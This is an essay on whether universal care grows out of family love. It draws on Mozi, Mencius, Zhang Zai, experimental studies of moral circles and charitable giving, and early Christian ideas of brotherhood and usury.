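A further objection is that impartial care harms filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 27 of This Is the Way*, a podcast on Chinese philosophy, treats Mozi's reply as one of his two main arguments. Mozi says that a devoted son wants other people to care for his parents and not rob them. He argues that the best way to achieve this is to care for other people's parents first, since people tend to return good treatment. He quotes an old poem in which someone throws a peach and gets a plum back.

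Here Mozi uses family feeling as the motive for helping strangers, so it is odd to charge him with having no father. But this motive gives the son reason to help other people's parents only as far as the help is likely to be returned, and no reason to care about them as much as his own. It also gives him little reason to help an old man with no children to repay the favour, and the childless old were among the people Mozi most wanted to protect.

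Mozi therefore relied on rulers as well. His critics said that people could no more practise impartial care than carry Mount Tai across a river. He replied that people had done much harder things to please their superiors. One king liked slender waists, and his subjects ate so little that they had to lean on walls to walk. Another trained his soldiers to advance into a burning boat at the sound of a drum. Mozi thought a ruler could use rewards and punishments to get people to practise impartial care within a generation.

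### What the Mohists asked of people

In practice, the Mohists' demands seem to have been fairly modest. The examples in their texts mostly concern doing no harm, being a dutiful father or son, helping neighbours, and supporting people without family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later Mohists held that people should care about everyone equally but do more for those close to them. *Jian ai and the Mohist attack of early Confucianism* (2013) goes further, arguing that *jian* means "inclusive" rather than "impartial", and that the chapters on *jian'ai* never objected to duties that vary with relationship.

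*Contesting Ren in Classical Chinese Philosophy* quotes an ancient story about Fu Tun, a Mohist leader, that is harder to reconcile with this milder picture. After Fu Tun's son killed someone, the king ordered his officials to spare him. Fu Tun refused the favour because Mohist law required death for murder, and he had his son killed. The narrator praises him as impartial. Still, a father can refuse to bend the law for his son and go on loving him more than anyone else, so the story is better evidence of Mohist justice than of Mohist affection.

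Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, argues that the later Mohists excluded robbers and others who do serious harm from their care, and told people to hate them. But the Mohists presumed innocence, so a man who knows that one of two people is a robber, but not which one, shouldn't hate them both. If Kim is right, "universal love" is a poor translation, since a person could forfeit this love by his conduct.

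### Mencius on fathers and two roots

Mencius, writing near the end of the fourth century BC, rejected the Mohist ideal of impartial care. He said it amounts to having no father, and that people with neither a father nor a ruler are animals. The remark about rulers was aimed at another rival, Yang Zhu, who taught people to live for themselves. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 28 of This Is the Way* distinguishes two readings of the charge against the Mohists. If Mencius meant that they treated their fathers like anybody else, he was probably wrong, since they put great weight on being a good son. He may instead have been criticizing their attitude. A son could feed and nurse his father while regarding him as one old man among many, and Mencius might well say that such a son has a father only in the biological sense.

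Mencius argues more carefully in his exchange with a Mohist called Yi Zhi. Mohists taught frugal funerals, but Yi Zhi had buried his parents lavishly, and Mencius pointed out that he had served them in a way his own school despised. Yi Zhi replied through a go-between that Confucians themselves praised ancient kings for treating the people as if caring for a baby. He took this to mean that people should care for everyone equally, though they begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really felt the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his brother's son. He said the old saying meant only that ordinary people, like a baby crawling towards a well, get into danger through no fault of their own. He added that Heaven gives each thing one root, but Yi Zhi had given it two.

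Scholars disagree about what the two roots are. On one modern reading, the first is human nature, which made Yi Zhi want to honour his parents, and the second is the doctrine that he should care for everyone equally. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century commentator whose readings became standard, took the root to be a person's parents. He reasoned that everyone comes from one father and one mother, so someone who treats all parents alike is acting as though they came from several families.

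Yi Zhi's position sounds quite reasonable today. Many universalists believe that everybody matters and that each person should start with those nearby. A doctrine of equal care can even explain why, since a son usually lives near his parents and knows what they need. But that isn't why Yi Zhi gave them an expensive funeral. Mencius made the point with a story about people in ancient times who threw their dead parents into a ditch, came back to find foxes and flies eating them, broke into a sweat, and went home for baskets and spades. Burial, on this account, began with a feeling about one's own parents, and no doctrine was needed. (Yi Zhi concedes, as opponents in such books generally do.)

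### What it means to extend care

Mencius still had to explain how anyone gets from caring for parents to caring for strangers. He answered that people extend the care they already have. The main example is King Xuan of Qi, a violent ruler who once invaded a neighbouring state and killed people who had welcomed his army with food. The king had seen a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius told him that a man who could pity an ox could care for his people. He said the king was able to do this but didn't, whereas no one could carry Mount Tai over the sea (Mozi's critics had used almost the same image). The king should treat the elders of his own family as elders, Mencius said, and then extend this to the elders of others.

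Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another’s Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, breaks the operation into steps:

- I care about one person and want something for them.
- Another person, though more distant, is similar in the ways that matter.
- So I want the same thing for that person too.

Scholars disagree about how the king's compassion for an ox should lead him to care for his people. Kwong-loi Shun stresses consistency, and Schwitzgebel largely agrees with him. On this reading, the king has already treated innocent suffering as a reason to spare the ox, so he contradicts himself when he ignores the suffering of his people. Van Norden and Philip Ivanhoe put more weight on cultivating compassion. In their view, the king has to recall how the ox affected him and attend to his people until they affect him in the same way.

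Van Norden makes a good objection to relying on consistency alone, since the king could also become consistent by letting the ox die. Strict consistency would also seem to require sparing the sheep, which Mencius didn't ask him to do. But relying on feeling is also a problem, because the king pitied the animal he saw, and no king can see each of his subjects. Mencius probably needed both judgement to pick out the new cases and feeling to supply the motive. A Mohist might reply that this judgement looks like a second root.

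Mencian extension is a mental operation, and it could lead to any of the three outcomes of kinship language. Someone who extended his care to his countrymen but no further would have produced a boundary shift. Mencius spoke of caring for everyone within the Four Seas, the known world, but he never wanted the care to be equal. Elsewhere he reserved affection for kin, benevolence for people in general, and a milder concern for animals and other things.

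### Zhang Zai's *Western Inscription*

Unlike Mozi, Zhang Zai (1020–1077) used kinship terms for all people. His *Western Inscription*, a short text he displayed on the west side of his teaching hall, opens by calling Heaven his father and Earth his mother. All people are therefore his siblings, and all things his companions. In the version from the University of Würzburg, the ruler is the eldest son of these parents and the great ministers are his stewards. Honouring the old means treating them as the family's elders. Exhausted, disabled and bereaved people are brothers in distress who have nobody to turn to.

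Zhang treats people as kin by descent, but he bases the duty to help them on duty to the parents. *The Meanings of Filial Piety and “One Principle and Many Manifestations”* describes Zhang's text as extending filial piety to Heaven and Earth. A good son looks after his brothers partly for his parents' sake, so someone who neglects a disabled stranger is being a bad son. Zhang thus made care for strangers part of filial piety, the duty that critics had accused Mozi of harming. He also kept the ranks of a Chinese family, so a subject who accepts the metaphor owes the ruler the deference due to an eldest brother.

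Yang Shi, a student of the philosopher Cheng Yi, wrote to his teacher that the text described the unity of all people without explaining how to act on it. He feared that it would lead readers to Mozi's impartial care. If everyone has the same father and mother, it is hard to see why a man should do more for his brother than for a stranger.

Cheng Yi replied that the *Western Inscription* teaches that "the principle is one but its manifestations are many", whereas Mozi had two roots and no distinctions. The word for manifestations, *fen*, can also mean a person's share or allotted duty. One principle of humaneness covers everyone but requires different things of a son, a neighbour and a minister. Cheng Yi warned that people who attend only to the differences become selfish, and that people who ignore them end up without a father. Zhu Xi later explained that all creatures have Heaven and Earth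 as parents, yet each person loves his own parents and children.

Cheng Yi could cite the eldest son, the stewards and the orphans as evidence that Zhang had different duties in mind, but these are differences of rank and need. Zhang never states in the text that a man's own brother has a stronger claim on him than a stranger does. Yang Shi had therefore noticed a real omission, which Cheng Yi filled with an idea from outside the text.

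His answer also comes close to the later Mohist view that people should care equally and benefit unequally. They still disagree about why family comes first. Yi Zhi thinks care has no degrees and a person begins applying it with their parents, while Cheng Yi thinks the right kind of care has degrees from the start. The two might act differently only when a son could do slightly more good by leaving his parents to help someone else's.

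### Extension and the Golden Rule

Schwitzgebel prefers Mencian extension to the Golden Rule for several reasons. The Golden Rule starts from how I want others to treat me, while extension starts from what I want for someone I love. A host who loves cherry pie and follows the Golden Rule too literally will serve it to a guest who hates it. To avoid this, he has to imagine being himself with the guest's tastes, when he could just find out what the guest likes. Schwitzgebel also finds it a little self-centred to reach every moral conclusion through one's own wishes. Hierocles' circles have the self in the middle, whereas the Confucian ones begin with the family.

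Extension can correct people who ask too little for themselves. A woman who never takes a holiday might notice that she would want one for her father, and conclude that she deserves one too. The Golden Rule starts from what she wants for herself, so it could lead her to think that he doesn't need one either.

Extension can also go wrong. A boy whose four-year-old sister loves a board game may wrongly assume that all four-year-old girls do. A more serious problem is that extension depends on which similarities matter. A man who favors his own child can reply that a stranger's child differs in the one respect he cares about, because it isn't his. Pointing out that both children feel pain won't refute him, though it may make him less comfortable with his position.

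Schwitzgebel distinguishes extension from enlarging the group one belongs to, for instance by coming to think of friends as "like family". Zhang Zai's description of all people as siblings is closer to the second method. Mencius's approach suits universalism better because the stranger can remain a stranger, whose claim to care rests on being hungry or frightened as one's own father might be.

### Do extension arguments raise donations?

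Schwitzgebel knows of no direct test of extension against the Golden Rule, but he and his colleagues have suggestive results. They collected 90 short arguments for giving to charity, mostly from philosophers and psychologists. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports the first study, in which 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average.

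Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning argument, which concerned trachoma, an infection that can blind children and that a $25 donation can prevent. They asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight, suggested $25,000 or more, and added that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. Someone who would pay $25,000 for their own child and gives a distant child one-thousandth of the weight should still pay the $25. Even a firm believer in graded love could therefore accept the argument, because it doesn't require caring equally about both children.

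The second study gave each of 8,982 people one of the 90 arguments. A graduate student who works on Chinese philosophy then identified six of the arguments as using Mencian extension, according to *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity* (2024), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind.

| Type of argument | Number of arguments | Average donation | Average for all other arguments |
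|---|---|---|---|
| Mencian extension | 6 | $3.85 | $3.38 |
| Perspective-taking, including imagining oneself in another's place | 8 | $3.29 | $3.43 |

The 47-cent lead for extension is unlikely to be chance if one takes the six arguments as given, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. The six also include the trachoma argument, which raised $4.88, the most of all 90. If each argument had about the same number of readers, the other five averaged roughly $3.64, a lead of about 26 cents, which is also about the margin of error. The trachoma argument's success may have little to do with extension, because it also mentions children, specific results, and large benefits at low cost, all of which went with higher donations in the researchers' later analysis.

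In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered experiment to test an argument that moved from a child drowning in a nearby pond to children far away, and attributed people's tendency to favour the near one to evolution. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child in need. Neither appeal depended on family, since the drowning child is a nearby stranger.

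Stories may work better than either kind of reasoning. The Splintered Mind's *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022) reports experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May in which narratives raised donations more than philosophical arguments did. This fits the reading of Mencius on which King Xuan needed to feel for his people as he had felt for the ox, and a proof that he was inconsistent would have helped him less.

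## Does love of family grow into concern for strangers? Evidence from children and adults

Lecky and Mencius both described concern as starting in the family and spreading outwards. This suggests that children feel duties to their family first and to strangers only later. Many psychologists have held a similar view. Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages, thought that children gradually learn through reasoning that all human beings have value. If so, the youngest children should have the narrowest sense of who must help whom.

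*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence to the contrary. Its most important case comes from *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022), which reports two studies of 1,140 children and adults in total, the second across five countries. Children aged about five to ten heard stories about another child who had fallen over or was hungry, and said whether a bystander had to help. The bystander was that child's parent, a friend or a stranger.

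| Country | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, USA | Parents, friends and strangers must all help | Only parents must help |
| India, Japan | Parents, friends and strangers must all help | Friends and strangers generally must still help |
| Uganda | Parents, friends and strangers must all help | Even more likely to say that friends and strangers must help |

In no country studied did children start by excusing strangers and later decide that strangers had a duty. But the review's title fits only Germany and the USA. Children's sense of a general duty mostly held steady in India and Japan and grew in Uganda. Children in some societies apparently learn to narrow that sense of duty.

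Results from other American experiments match the first column. Children of three to five thought people had to help whether or not they knew the person in need, and gave reasons like "She needs help". Julia Marshall and Matti Wilks asked five- to nine-year-olds whether a bystander had to help an adult who was physically near or far away. Younger children were more likely to say yes at either distance, and they talked about how bad the situation was. Older children tended to say that nobody has to help anyone, because people can choose what they do. This answer doesn't favour family. The older children may have learned a rule about personal freedom, with the side effect that strangers lost their claim to help.

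Marshall and colleagues find a similar change with animals. American children tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person over a hundred dogs. However, when Karri Neldner and colleagues had children sort people and animals into circles of concern, ten-year-olds put more people and fewer animals in the centre than four-year-olds did. Children may therefore come to care about more people as they grow older, even as they care about fewer animals.

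Love of family could still come first, developing before the age at which these studies begin. Five-year-olds have already had years of care, and infants expect people in close relationships to respond to each other's distress. Preferences for one's own group also start early. Hamer and McFarland (2023), in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, cite findings that newborns prefer the sound of their native language and that five-year-olds would rather befriend a child without a foreign accent. A child can evidently think that a stranger must help and still prefer familiar company.

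### What children say and what they share

Marshall and colleagues study judgements rather than behaviour. They argue that judgements show more clearly whom a child considers worthy of help, because people often fail to act on their judgements for other reasons, such as the sacrifice involved. This is a reasonable way to map a moral circle, but a five-year-old who says that a stranger must help gives up nothing by saying so. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the circle may narrow with age because young children do not yet grasp that helping one person can leave less for another. If so, young children's judgements may be generous partly because they overlook this trade-off. Another explanation is that parents and teachers tell young children to be kind to everyone, and the children learn the exceptions later.

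Some studies of sharing support the older view that concern expands. As children grow, they give more stickers to strangers and become more willing to give up their own resources to correct an inequality that affects someone else. They also become more likely to insist on equal shares for members of other groups. In other studies, however, children discriminate more between close and distant people as they get older, and Marshall and colleagues think the behavioural evidence is too mixed for a firm conclusion.

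Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. Suppose a five-year-old with ten stickers would give two to her brother or one to a stranger, and at ten she would give seven to her brother or three to a stranger. Her gifts to strangers have tripled, which looks like an expanding circle of concern, but the gap between brother and stranger has grown from one sticker to four, which looks like increasing favouritism. She may have become less selfish, with her brother gaining most.

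### Does a loving home lead to concern for humanity?

If concern for strangers grows out of love within the family, adults from affectionate homes should care more about people in general. Researchers can test this with the Identification With All Humanity scale, which McFarland, Webb and Brown published in 2012. People answer each of its nine questions, such as how close they feel to a group, separately for their community, their country and human beings everywhere. According to Hamer and McFarland, people who identify strongly with all humanity are more likely to support human rights, volunteer and give to international charities.

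Upbringing in general predicts these scores poorly. Hamer and McFarland report that earlier research found no relationship with any of seven broad features of parenting, including affection. Another study found a weak link with having parents who accepted their children and gave them independence.

Experience outside the family better predicts how much adults identify with humanity. Hamer and McFarland asked 313 American students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles about their early lives. People who remembered experiences such as having friends from other groups, growing up among different kinds of people, or exchanging help with them identified more with humanity as adults. This held after the researchers accounted for empathy, openness to experience and ethnocentrism. The evidence depends on memory, and someone who feels close to all humanity may recall such friendships more readily.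 Still, it is some evidence against the view that family love spreads by itself. It is compatible with Mencius's view that extending care takes deliberate effort, which loving parents don't always teach.

Some people who took great risks for strangers have spoken of humanity as a family. Hamer and McFarland quote a researcher who interviewed people who had rescued Jews and others during the Second World War and heard them speak "over and over again" of belonging to one human family. The interviews can't show whether the rescuers acted because of this idea or used it to describe what they had done.

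### How adults judge someone who passes over a relative

Peter Singer gives 40 percent of his income to charities that help strangers. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and said that perhaps it was harder than he had thought "because it is different when it's your mother". McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) begin *What We Owe to Family* with this story and ask how people would have judged him if he had kept helping strangers instead.

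They ran five preregistered studies of American adults, with final samples of 193 to 388 people. In one story, John sees a stranger moving into a flat down the hall and helps with her furniture. In another, the new neighbour is a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In a third, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and he helps only one of them. Participants then rated how good John was as a person.

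In the first study, which had 209 participants and used a scale from 1 to 7, helpers who faced only one person in need scored higher for helping a stranger (6.27) than for helping a relative (6.07). When helpers had to choose between the two, those who chose the relative scored higher (5.35) than those who chose the stranger (4.91).

Later studies added stories about people who helped nobody, such as John, who stays in his flat and plays video games. The fifth study also included stories about people whose jobs require fairness, such as a professor with emails from two students, one of them her cousin's daughter. The table gives the average ratings of moral goodness in that study, where 4 means neither good nor bad.

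| What the person did | Everyday setting: stranger | Everyday setting: relative | Job requiring fairness: stranger | Job requiring fairness: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need | 6.22 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped this person instead of the other | 4.56 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help the only person in need | 3.81 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In everyday settings, the presence of a neglected relative lowered the rating for helping a stranger by 1.66 points. A neglected stranger lowered the rating for helping a relative by only 0.72. The man who chose the stranger still stayed above the neutral point, and participants thought much better of him than of someone who simply ignored a cousin. (The small advantage for helping a lone stranger over a lone relative was significant in only two of the five everyday comparisons, though it appeared when the researchers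 combined the studies.)

Kindness to a stranger therefore looks generous unless a relative has a stronger claim to it, in which case it looks like a fault. McManus and colleagues also asked how far each person had fulfilled an obligation. In the everyday stories, choosing the stranger scored 4.00 and choosing the relative 5.21, a wider gap than for goodness. The gap for trustworthiness was similar, at 4.43 against 5.44. One reason may be that a man who passes over his cousin seems not to recognise special duties, which matters to anyone who might come to depend on him. Mencius seems to have suspected something like this when he accused the Mohists of having no father. But people don't apply "family first" everywhere, since they rated the professor lower for favouring her cousin's daughter than for choosing the other student.

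Most of the relatives in the stories were cousins or more distant, and none was emotionally close to the helper. Observers still thought the helper had a duty to them, even with no shared childhood or past favours to repay. This gives more support to kinship by descent than the evidence about siblings who grew up apart, because a known blood tie can apparently create a duty even where there is little feeling. But the cousins were real, and the researchers didn't test whether calling the stranger a cousin would have the same effect.

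McManus and colleagues suggest that people who promote concern for strangers should describe the good it does and avoid drawing attention to what families might lose. They warn that arguing for equal treatment of strangers and relatives may fail because it reminds listeners of their duties to their families. Calling strangers brothers might also remind listeners of those duties, since it invites comparison with actual brothers. All participants were American, and McManus and colleagues expect a larger penalty for neglecting relatives in cultures that put more weight on relationship duties.

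### Do love of family and concern for strangers compete?

Observers may treat love of family and concern for strangers as rivals even if a person can easily have both. One way to find out is to measure both in the same people. *Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale on which people place each of 30 targets, including relatives, foreigners, animals, plants and murderers, in one of four zones. The inner circle, which scores 3 points, is for those who deserve the highest concern and for whose treatment the person feels responsible. The outer circle scores 2, the fringes score 1, and anything outside the moral boundary scores 0. Totals range from 0 to 90, and each group of three targets can score up to 9.

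Among 117 Americans, concern averaged 8.90 out of 9 for family and friends, 6.40 for their own group, 4.52 for out-groups and 1.10 for villains. Concern for family and friends had almost no relationship with concern for out-groups (a correlation of 0.05, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises). This gives universalists little reassurance, because nearly everyone gave family and friends the highest possible score, so the scale can't show whether people who care more about foreigners care slightly less about their parents.

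The scale does predict what people say they would give up. In a second sample of 119, people who scored higher said they were somewhat more willing to donate a kidney to people outside their family (a correlation of 0.25), though the donation was hypothetical.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, used a version of this scale and the Identification With All Humanity scale in China. They expected concern there to decline clearly with social distance, citing the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who compared Chinese social ties to the ripples around a stone thrown into a lake. In their first sample of 301 people, concern fell from 2.86 out of 3 for family and close friends to 1.57 for people on the fringes, such as foreigners and refugees. People who identified more with humanity cared more about those on the fringes (a correlation of 0.38) and no less about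 family and friends (0.04). People who cared more about one group also tended to care more about the other (0.29). This fits a later experiment in which a talk about shared ancestry raised attachment to several groups at once.

The Chinese scores for family and friends were also close to the maximum, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. (The statistical grouping was a little odd as well, because it put spouses with co-workers and soldiers instead of with family.)

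Zhao and colleagues then tried to change how 151 participants felt. About half saw a picture of the Earth, read a text about humanity and answered a question about how they would uphold the human family. The others saw a blank image and answered a question about the colour white. The gap between concern for family and friends and concern for the fringes was 1.20 points in the first group and 1.58 in the second.

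This is a large difference for a few minutes' reading. But the participants had just explained how to uphold the human family, so many could have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. The main comparison used only the gap, which would shrink whether people cared more about refugees or less about their parents. The control group also didn't get a neutrally worded message about humanity, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "family". The researchers think a brief message may change how people map their moral concern more easily than it changes what they are willing to sacrifice.

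### Family, nation and world in politics

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, compared American liberals and conservatives, along with some people from other countries. In their first study, 3,364 people rated their love for family, friends and everybody else separately. Conservatives reported slightly more love of family and slightly less love of friends, but political views accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in each (both correlations were 0.065 in size). Liberals reported more love for all others, and political views accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in those ratings.

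The differences were much larger for nation and world. Among about 14,000 people who answered the Identification With All Humanity questions, conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity. These figures describe differences between political groups, so they don't show that a person who came to care more about the world would care less about the nation. They are even weaker evidence that the person would care less about family.

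The online samples contained far more liberals than conservatives, but a nationally representative American survey gave similar results. Canada, Australia and Western Europe also followed the American pattern, while Eastern European countries varied more. Marshall and colleagues cite research in 36 countries linking lower trust in other people to a narrower moral circle. Trust may affect how far concern reaches, but this comparison can't show which comes first.

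### Fixed totals and free ratings

How researchers ask the question partly determines whether family and strangers seem to compete for moral concern. In the studies described so far, people could rate everyone highly. Waytz and colleagues also asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among sixteen groups, ranging from immediate family to all things in existence, so giving more to one group left less for the others. More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to human beings (r = 0.32).

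A fixed total can create the appearance of a rivalry. Suppose Ruth would freely rate her concern for family at 10 and for strangers at 2, while Omar would rate his at 10 and 8. They love their families equally. If each must divide 100 points in the same proportions, the results look quite different:

| | Free rating: family | Free rating: strangers | Share of 100 points: family | Share of 100 points: strangers |
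|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 2 | 83 | 17 |
| Omar | 10 | 8 | 56 | 44 |

Omar now seems to love his family much less than Ruth loves hers. With two groups and a fixed total, the correlation between the two amounts is always −1, whatever people feel. With sixteen groups whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is −1/15, or about −0.07, so the distortion is smaller but still present.

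Waytz and colleagues saw the problem and ran the task again with 263 people, who could hand out as many units as they liked. Their totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. The main analysis then used the proportion that each person gave to humans. Because proportions must add up to one, this restored the trade-off that the new instructions had removed. The correlation between that proportion and conservatism fell to 0.14. Liberals and conservatives didn't differ in the total amounts they gave, which the researchers take as evidence that the two sides have about the same amount of concern but distribute it differently. Totals that vary so much are weak support for that conclusion. Both versions of the task also compared humans with animals, plants and other things, so neither directly tested whether strangers gain at the expense of family.

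Free ratings have the opposite weakness. Some people choose high numbers for everything, which makes love of family and concern for strangers appear to rise together even if they don't. This could explain part of the positive correlation in China. Ratings also don't require trade-offs, so a respondent can report the highest concern for both a parent and a refugee without deciding which of them to help when there isn't time for both.

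The better measure depends on the kind of concern. Free ratings suit restraint and legal rights reasonably well, while a fixed total is more realistic for money and time. Children's behaviour may reflect a similar difference. McManus and colleagues cite research in which children guided others to give more resources to family than to strangers, whereas the young children in the five-country study, who didn't have to choose between people, said everyone must help.

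Even studies that ask people to divide a fixed total between family and strangers usually don't let them keep any of it. But the extra care for strangers could come out of the giver's own leisure or spending money, as with Hierocles' circles. To tell whether concern for strangers competes with love of family, researchers would have to let people keep part of the total for themselves.

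## Christian brotherhood, from the early churches to the 2025 dispute over the order of love

The first Christian churches were small groups of mostly unrelated people who called one another brothers and sisters. According to the New Testament scholar Trebilco, the Greek word *adelphoi* ("brothers", or "brothers and sisters") is the New Testament's most common term for addressing or describing fellow believers. It occurs 271 times when it does not refer to actual siblings. Many of these uses come from Paul, a Jewish missionary who founded churches around the eastern Mediterranean in the 40s and 50s AD. Burke (2000) finds that Paul uses family terms especially often in his earliest surviving letter, to the Christians of Thessalonica.

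Jews already called one another brothers, as descendants of Abraham, but in their surviving letters they rarely used the word for anyone else. One exception is a letter to the Spartans in the First Book of Maccabees, which treats them as descendants of Abraham too. Paul used the word for Gentiles, meaning non-Jews, who made up most of his readers. He told the Galatians that faith had made them children of Abraham, and the Romans that God had adopted them. Kinship still depended on descent, but anyone could become a descendant of Abraham by converting. Greeks and Romans often wrote "brother" to colleagues as a courtesy, so some of Paul's readers may have taken the word more lightly than he meant it.

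Paul attached definite duties to Christian brotherhood. He told believers not to sue one another in pagan courts. Those who saw nothing wrong with eating meat from pagan sacrifices were to give it up if their example might lead a brother to act against his conscience. Paul sent the slave Onesimus back to his owner, Philemon, and asked Philemon to receive him as a beloved brother, though he never plainly asked him to free Onesimus. He also collected money, in an amount now unknown, from his Gentile churches for poor believers in Jerusalem. The collection is good evidence that Christian brotherhood could reach beyond people who met every week, because the givers were helping foreigners whom most of them would never see.

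The family of believers also had ranks. McGee argues that Paul established kinship with his converts and then appealed to their family loyalty. Paul sometimes called himself their father and claimed a father's right to obedience.

Paul told the Galatians to do good to everyone, especially to those in the household of faith. This rule is both universalist and partial, and in practice most of the effort may have gone to fellow believers. *Matthew 25:40 and 'The Least of These'* (Ireland, 2026) cites the historian Sherman Gray's finding that Christian charity focused without exception on the Christian community in the time of the apostolic fathers, the church writers who followed the apostles. The Christian Century describes Joseph Hellerman's argument that Christianity grew quickly mainly because the church served as a surrogate family. He may be right, though the meals, company and help in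 illness may have mattered more than calling one another family.

### "The least of these my brothers"

Some of Jesus's sayings extend concern further than Paul's letters do. In the Sermon on the Mount, he tells people to love their enemies and asks what is so good about greeting only one's brothers, since even pagans do that. In Luke's Gospel, a lawyer asks him who counts as a neighbour, and Jesus answers with a story about a man left half dead by robbers. A priest and a Levite, both fellow Jews, walk past. A Samaritan, from a people on bad terms with the Jews, bandages the man and pays for his lodging. Jesus then asks which of the three was a neighbour to him. This is the best-known Christian story about helping a foreigner, and Jesus tells it without calling the Samaritan a brother or using any other family word.

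In Matthew 25, a king judges the nations, dividing them as a shepherd divides sheep from goats. He welcomes the people who fed him when he was hungry, took him in when he was a stranger and visited him in prison. They can't remember doing any of this, and he explains that they did it for him when they did it for "one of the least of these my brothers". The people who gave no help go to eternal punishment, so it matters a great deal who the brothers are.

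Many modern readers think "the least of these my brothers" in Matthew 25 means all people in need. The scene includes every nation, and the king lists kinds of need without mentioning beliefs. The righteous are also surprised, which would be odd if they had knowingly welcomed Christ's messengers. When the king addresses the condemned, he repeats "the least of these" but leaves out "my brothers".

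Other scholars think the brothers are Christians, or more narrowly missionaries. Keener, in *Who are “the least of these” in Matthew 25:40?*, points out that elsewhere in Matthew Jesus calls his disciples brothers. In chapter 10 Jesus promises a reward to anyone who gives a disciple a cup of cold water. Ireland, who favours the missionary reading, adds that if the brothers were all the world's poor, the poor would apparently escape judgment, because the king judges the nations by how they treated the brothers. He answers the point about surprise by arguing that people can know they turned a missionary away without knowing that they turned Christ away.

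Gray surveyed how Christians had read the verse over the centuries, and Ireland reports his counts. Of 504 uses between the second century and AD 750, 62 percent didn't make clear who the brothers were, 33 percent meant Christians and 5 percent meant everyone in need. Christians were therefore the intended meaning in about 87 percent of the uses that made it clear. Seventeen of 21 medieval authors and 29 of 36 from the Renaissance and Reformation also took the brothers to be Christians. No eighteenth-century author in the survey took them to be everyone in need, a reading that became common only in the modern era.

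These figures are less certain than they look. Burk, a theologian who defends the narrow reading, reports 68 percent for the Middle Ages and 74 percent for the Renaissance and Reformation from the same book, apparently because the percentages count different things. He also lists the fourth-century preacher John Chrysostom as a supporter of the narrow reading, while the commentator Dale Allison, in a list quoted in Crossmap's *Who are "my brothers?"*, lists him under the wide one. Chrysostom seems to have supported both readings at different times. Most early writers didn't specify which reading they meant, so a congregation could easily have heard the verse as a call to feed anyone who was hungry.

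The narrow reading is probably right about what "brothers" means in Matthew. If the brothers are missionaries, the passage describes how other people treat Christians, not Christian charity. Lamar Cope, who reads it this way, says that anyone who wants a wider ethic has to look elsewhere in the New Testament. Burk has applied the phrase to Christian florists and bakers in legal trouble for refusing to serve gay weddings. But many Christians have fed strangers because they thought the verse meant everyone, so the broad reading has widened their concern even if it is wrong.

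### Lending to a brother and lending to a foreigner

Lending at interest is a better test of brotherhood than sermons are, because a lender who follows the rule gives up money. Deuteronomy 23:19–20 forbids Israelites to charge interest to a brother and allows them to charge a foreigner. At 10 percent a year, a foreigner who borrowed 100 pieces of silver would owe 110, and a brother would owe 100. ("Usury" now means excessive interest, but for most of Christian history it meant any interest at all.)

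Issler (2016) argues in *Lending and Interest in the OT* that the law has little to do with ethnicity. Similar laws in Exodus and Leviticus forbid interest on loans to the poor, and Leviticus requires Israelites to support an impoverished brother as they would a resident stranger. Issler therefore takes the "brother" in Deuteronomy to be a poor borrower and the "foreigner" to be a travelling merchant who wants capital. This is plausible as economics, since borrowing to eat differs from borrowing to trade. But Deuteronomy uses the same pair of words when it requires the king to be a brother and not a foreigner, and there they can't mean a poor borrower and a merchant.

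Christians inherited Deuteronomy's law, which banned charging interest to a brother but allowed charging it to a foreigner, and anyone could join their religion. Clement of Alexandria, writing around AD 200, may have thought that the ban covered only loans to fellow believers. In the fourth century, Ambrose of Milan narrowed the exception, allowing interest only from an enemy whom one could rightly kill in war.

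The American historian Benjamin Nelson based a theory on this history in *The Idea of Usury* (1949). The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Nelson, Benjamin* summarises the theory in three stages, which correspond roughly to the following lending rules.

| Stage | Period | Interest from a brother | Interest from an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal brotherhood | Ancient Judaism and early Christianity | Forbidden | Allowed |
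| Universal brotherhood | From the twelfth century | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Universal otherhood | From the Reformation | Allowed | Allowed |

Lenders treat everyone alike in both later stages, but medieval lenders do so by treating outsiders like brothers (extension), and lenders after the Reformation do so by treating brothers like outsiders (dilution). Nelson says of this dilution that all become brothers by becoming equally others.

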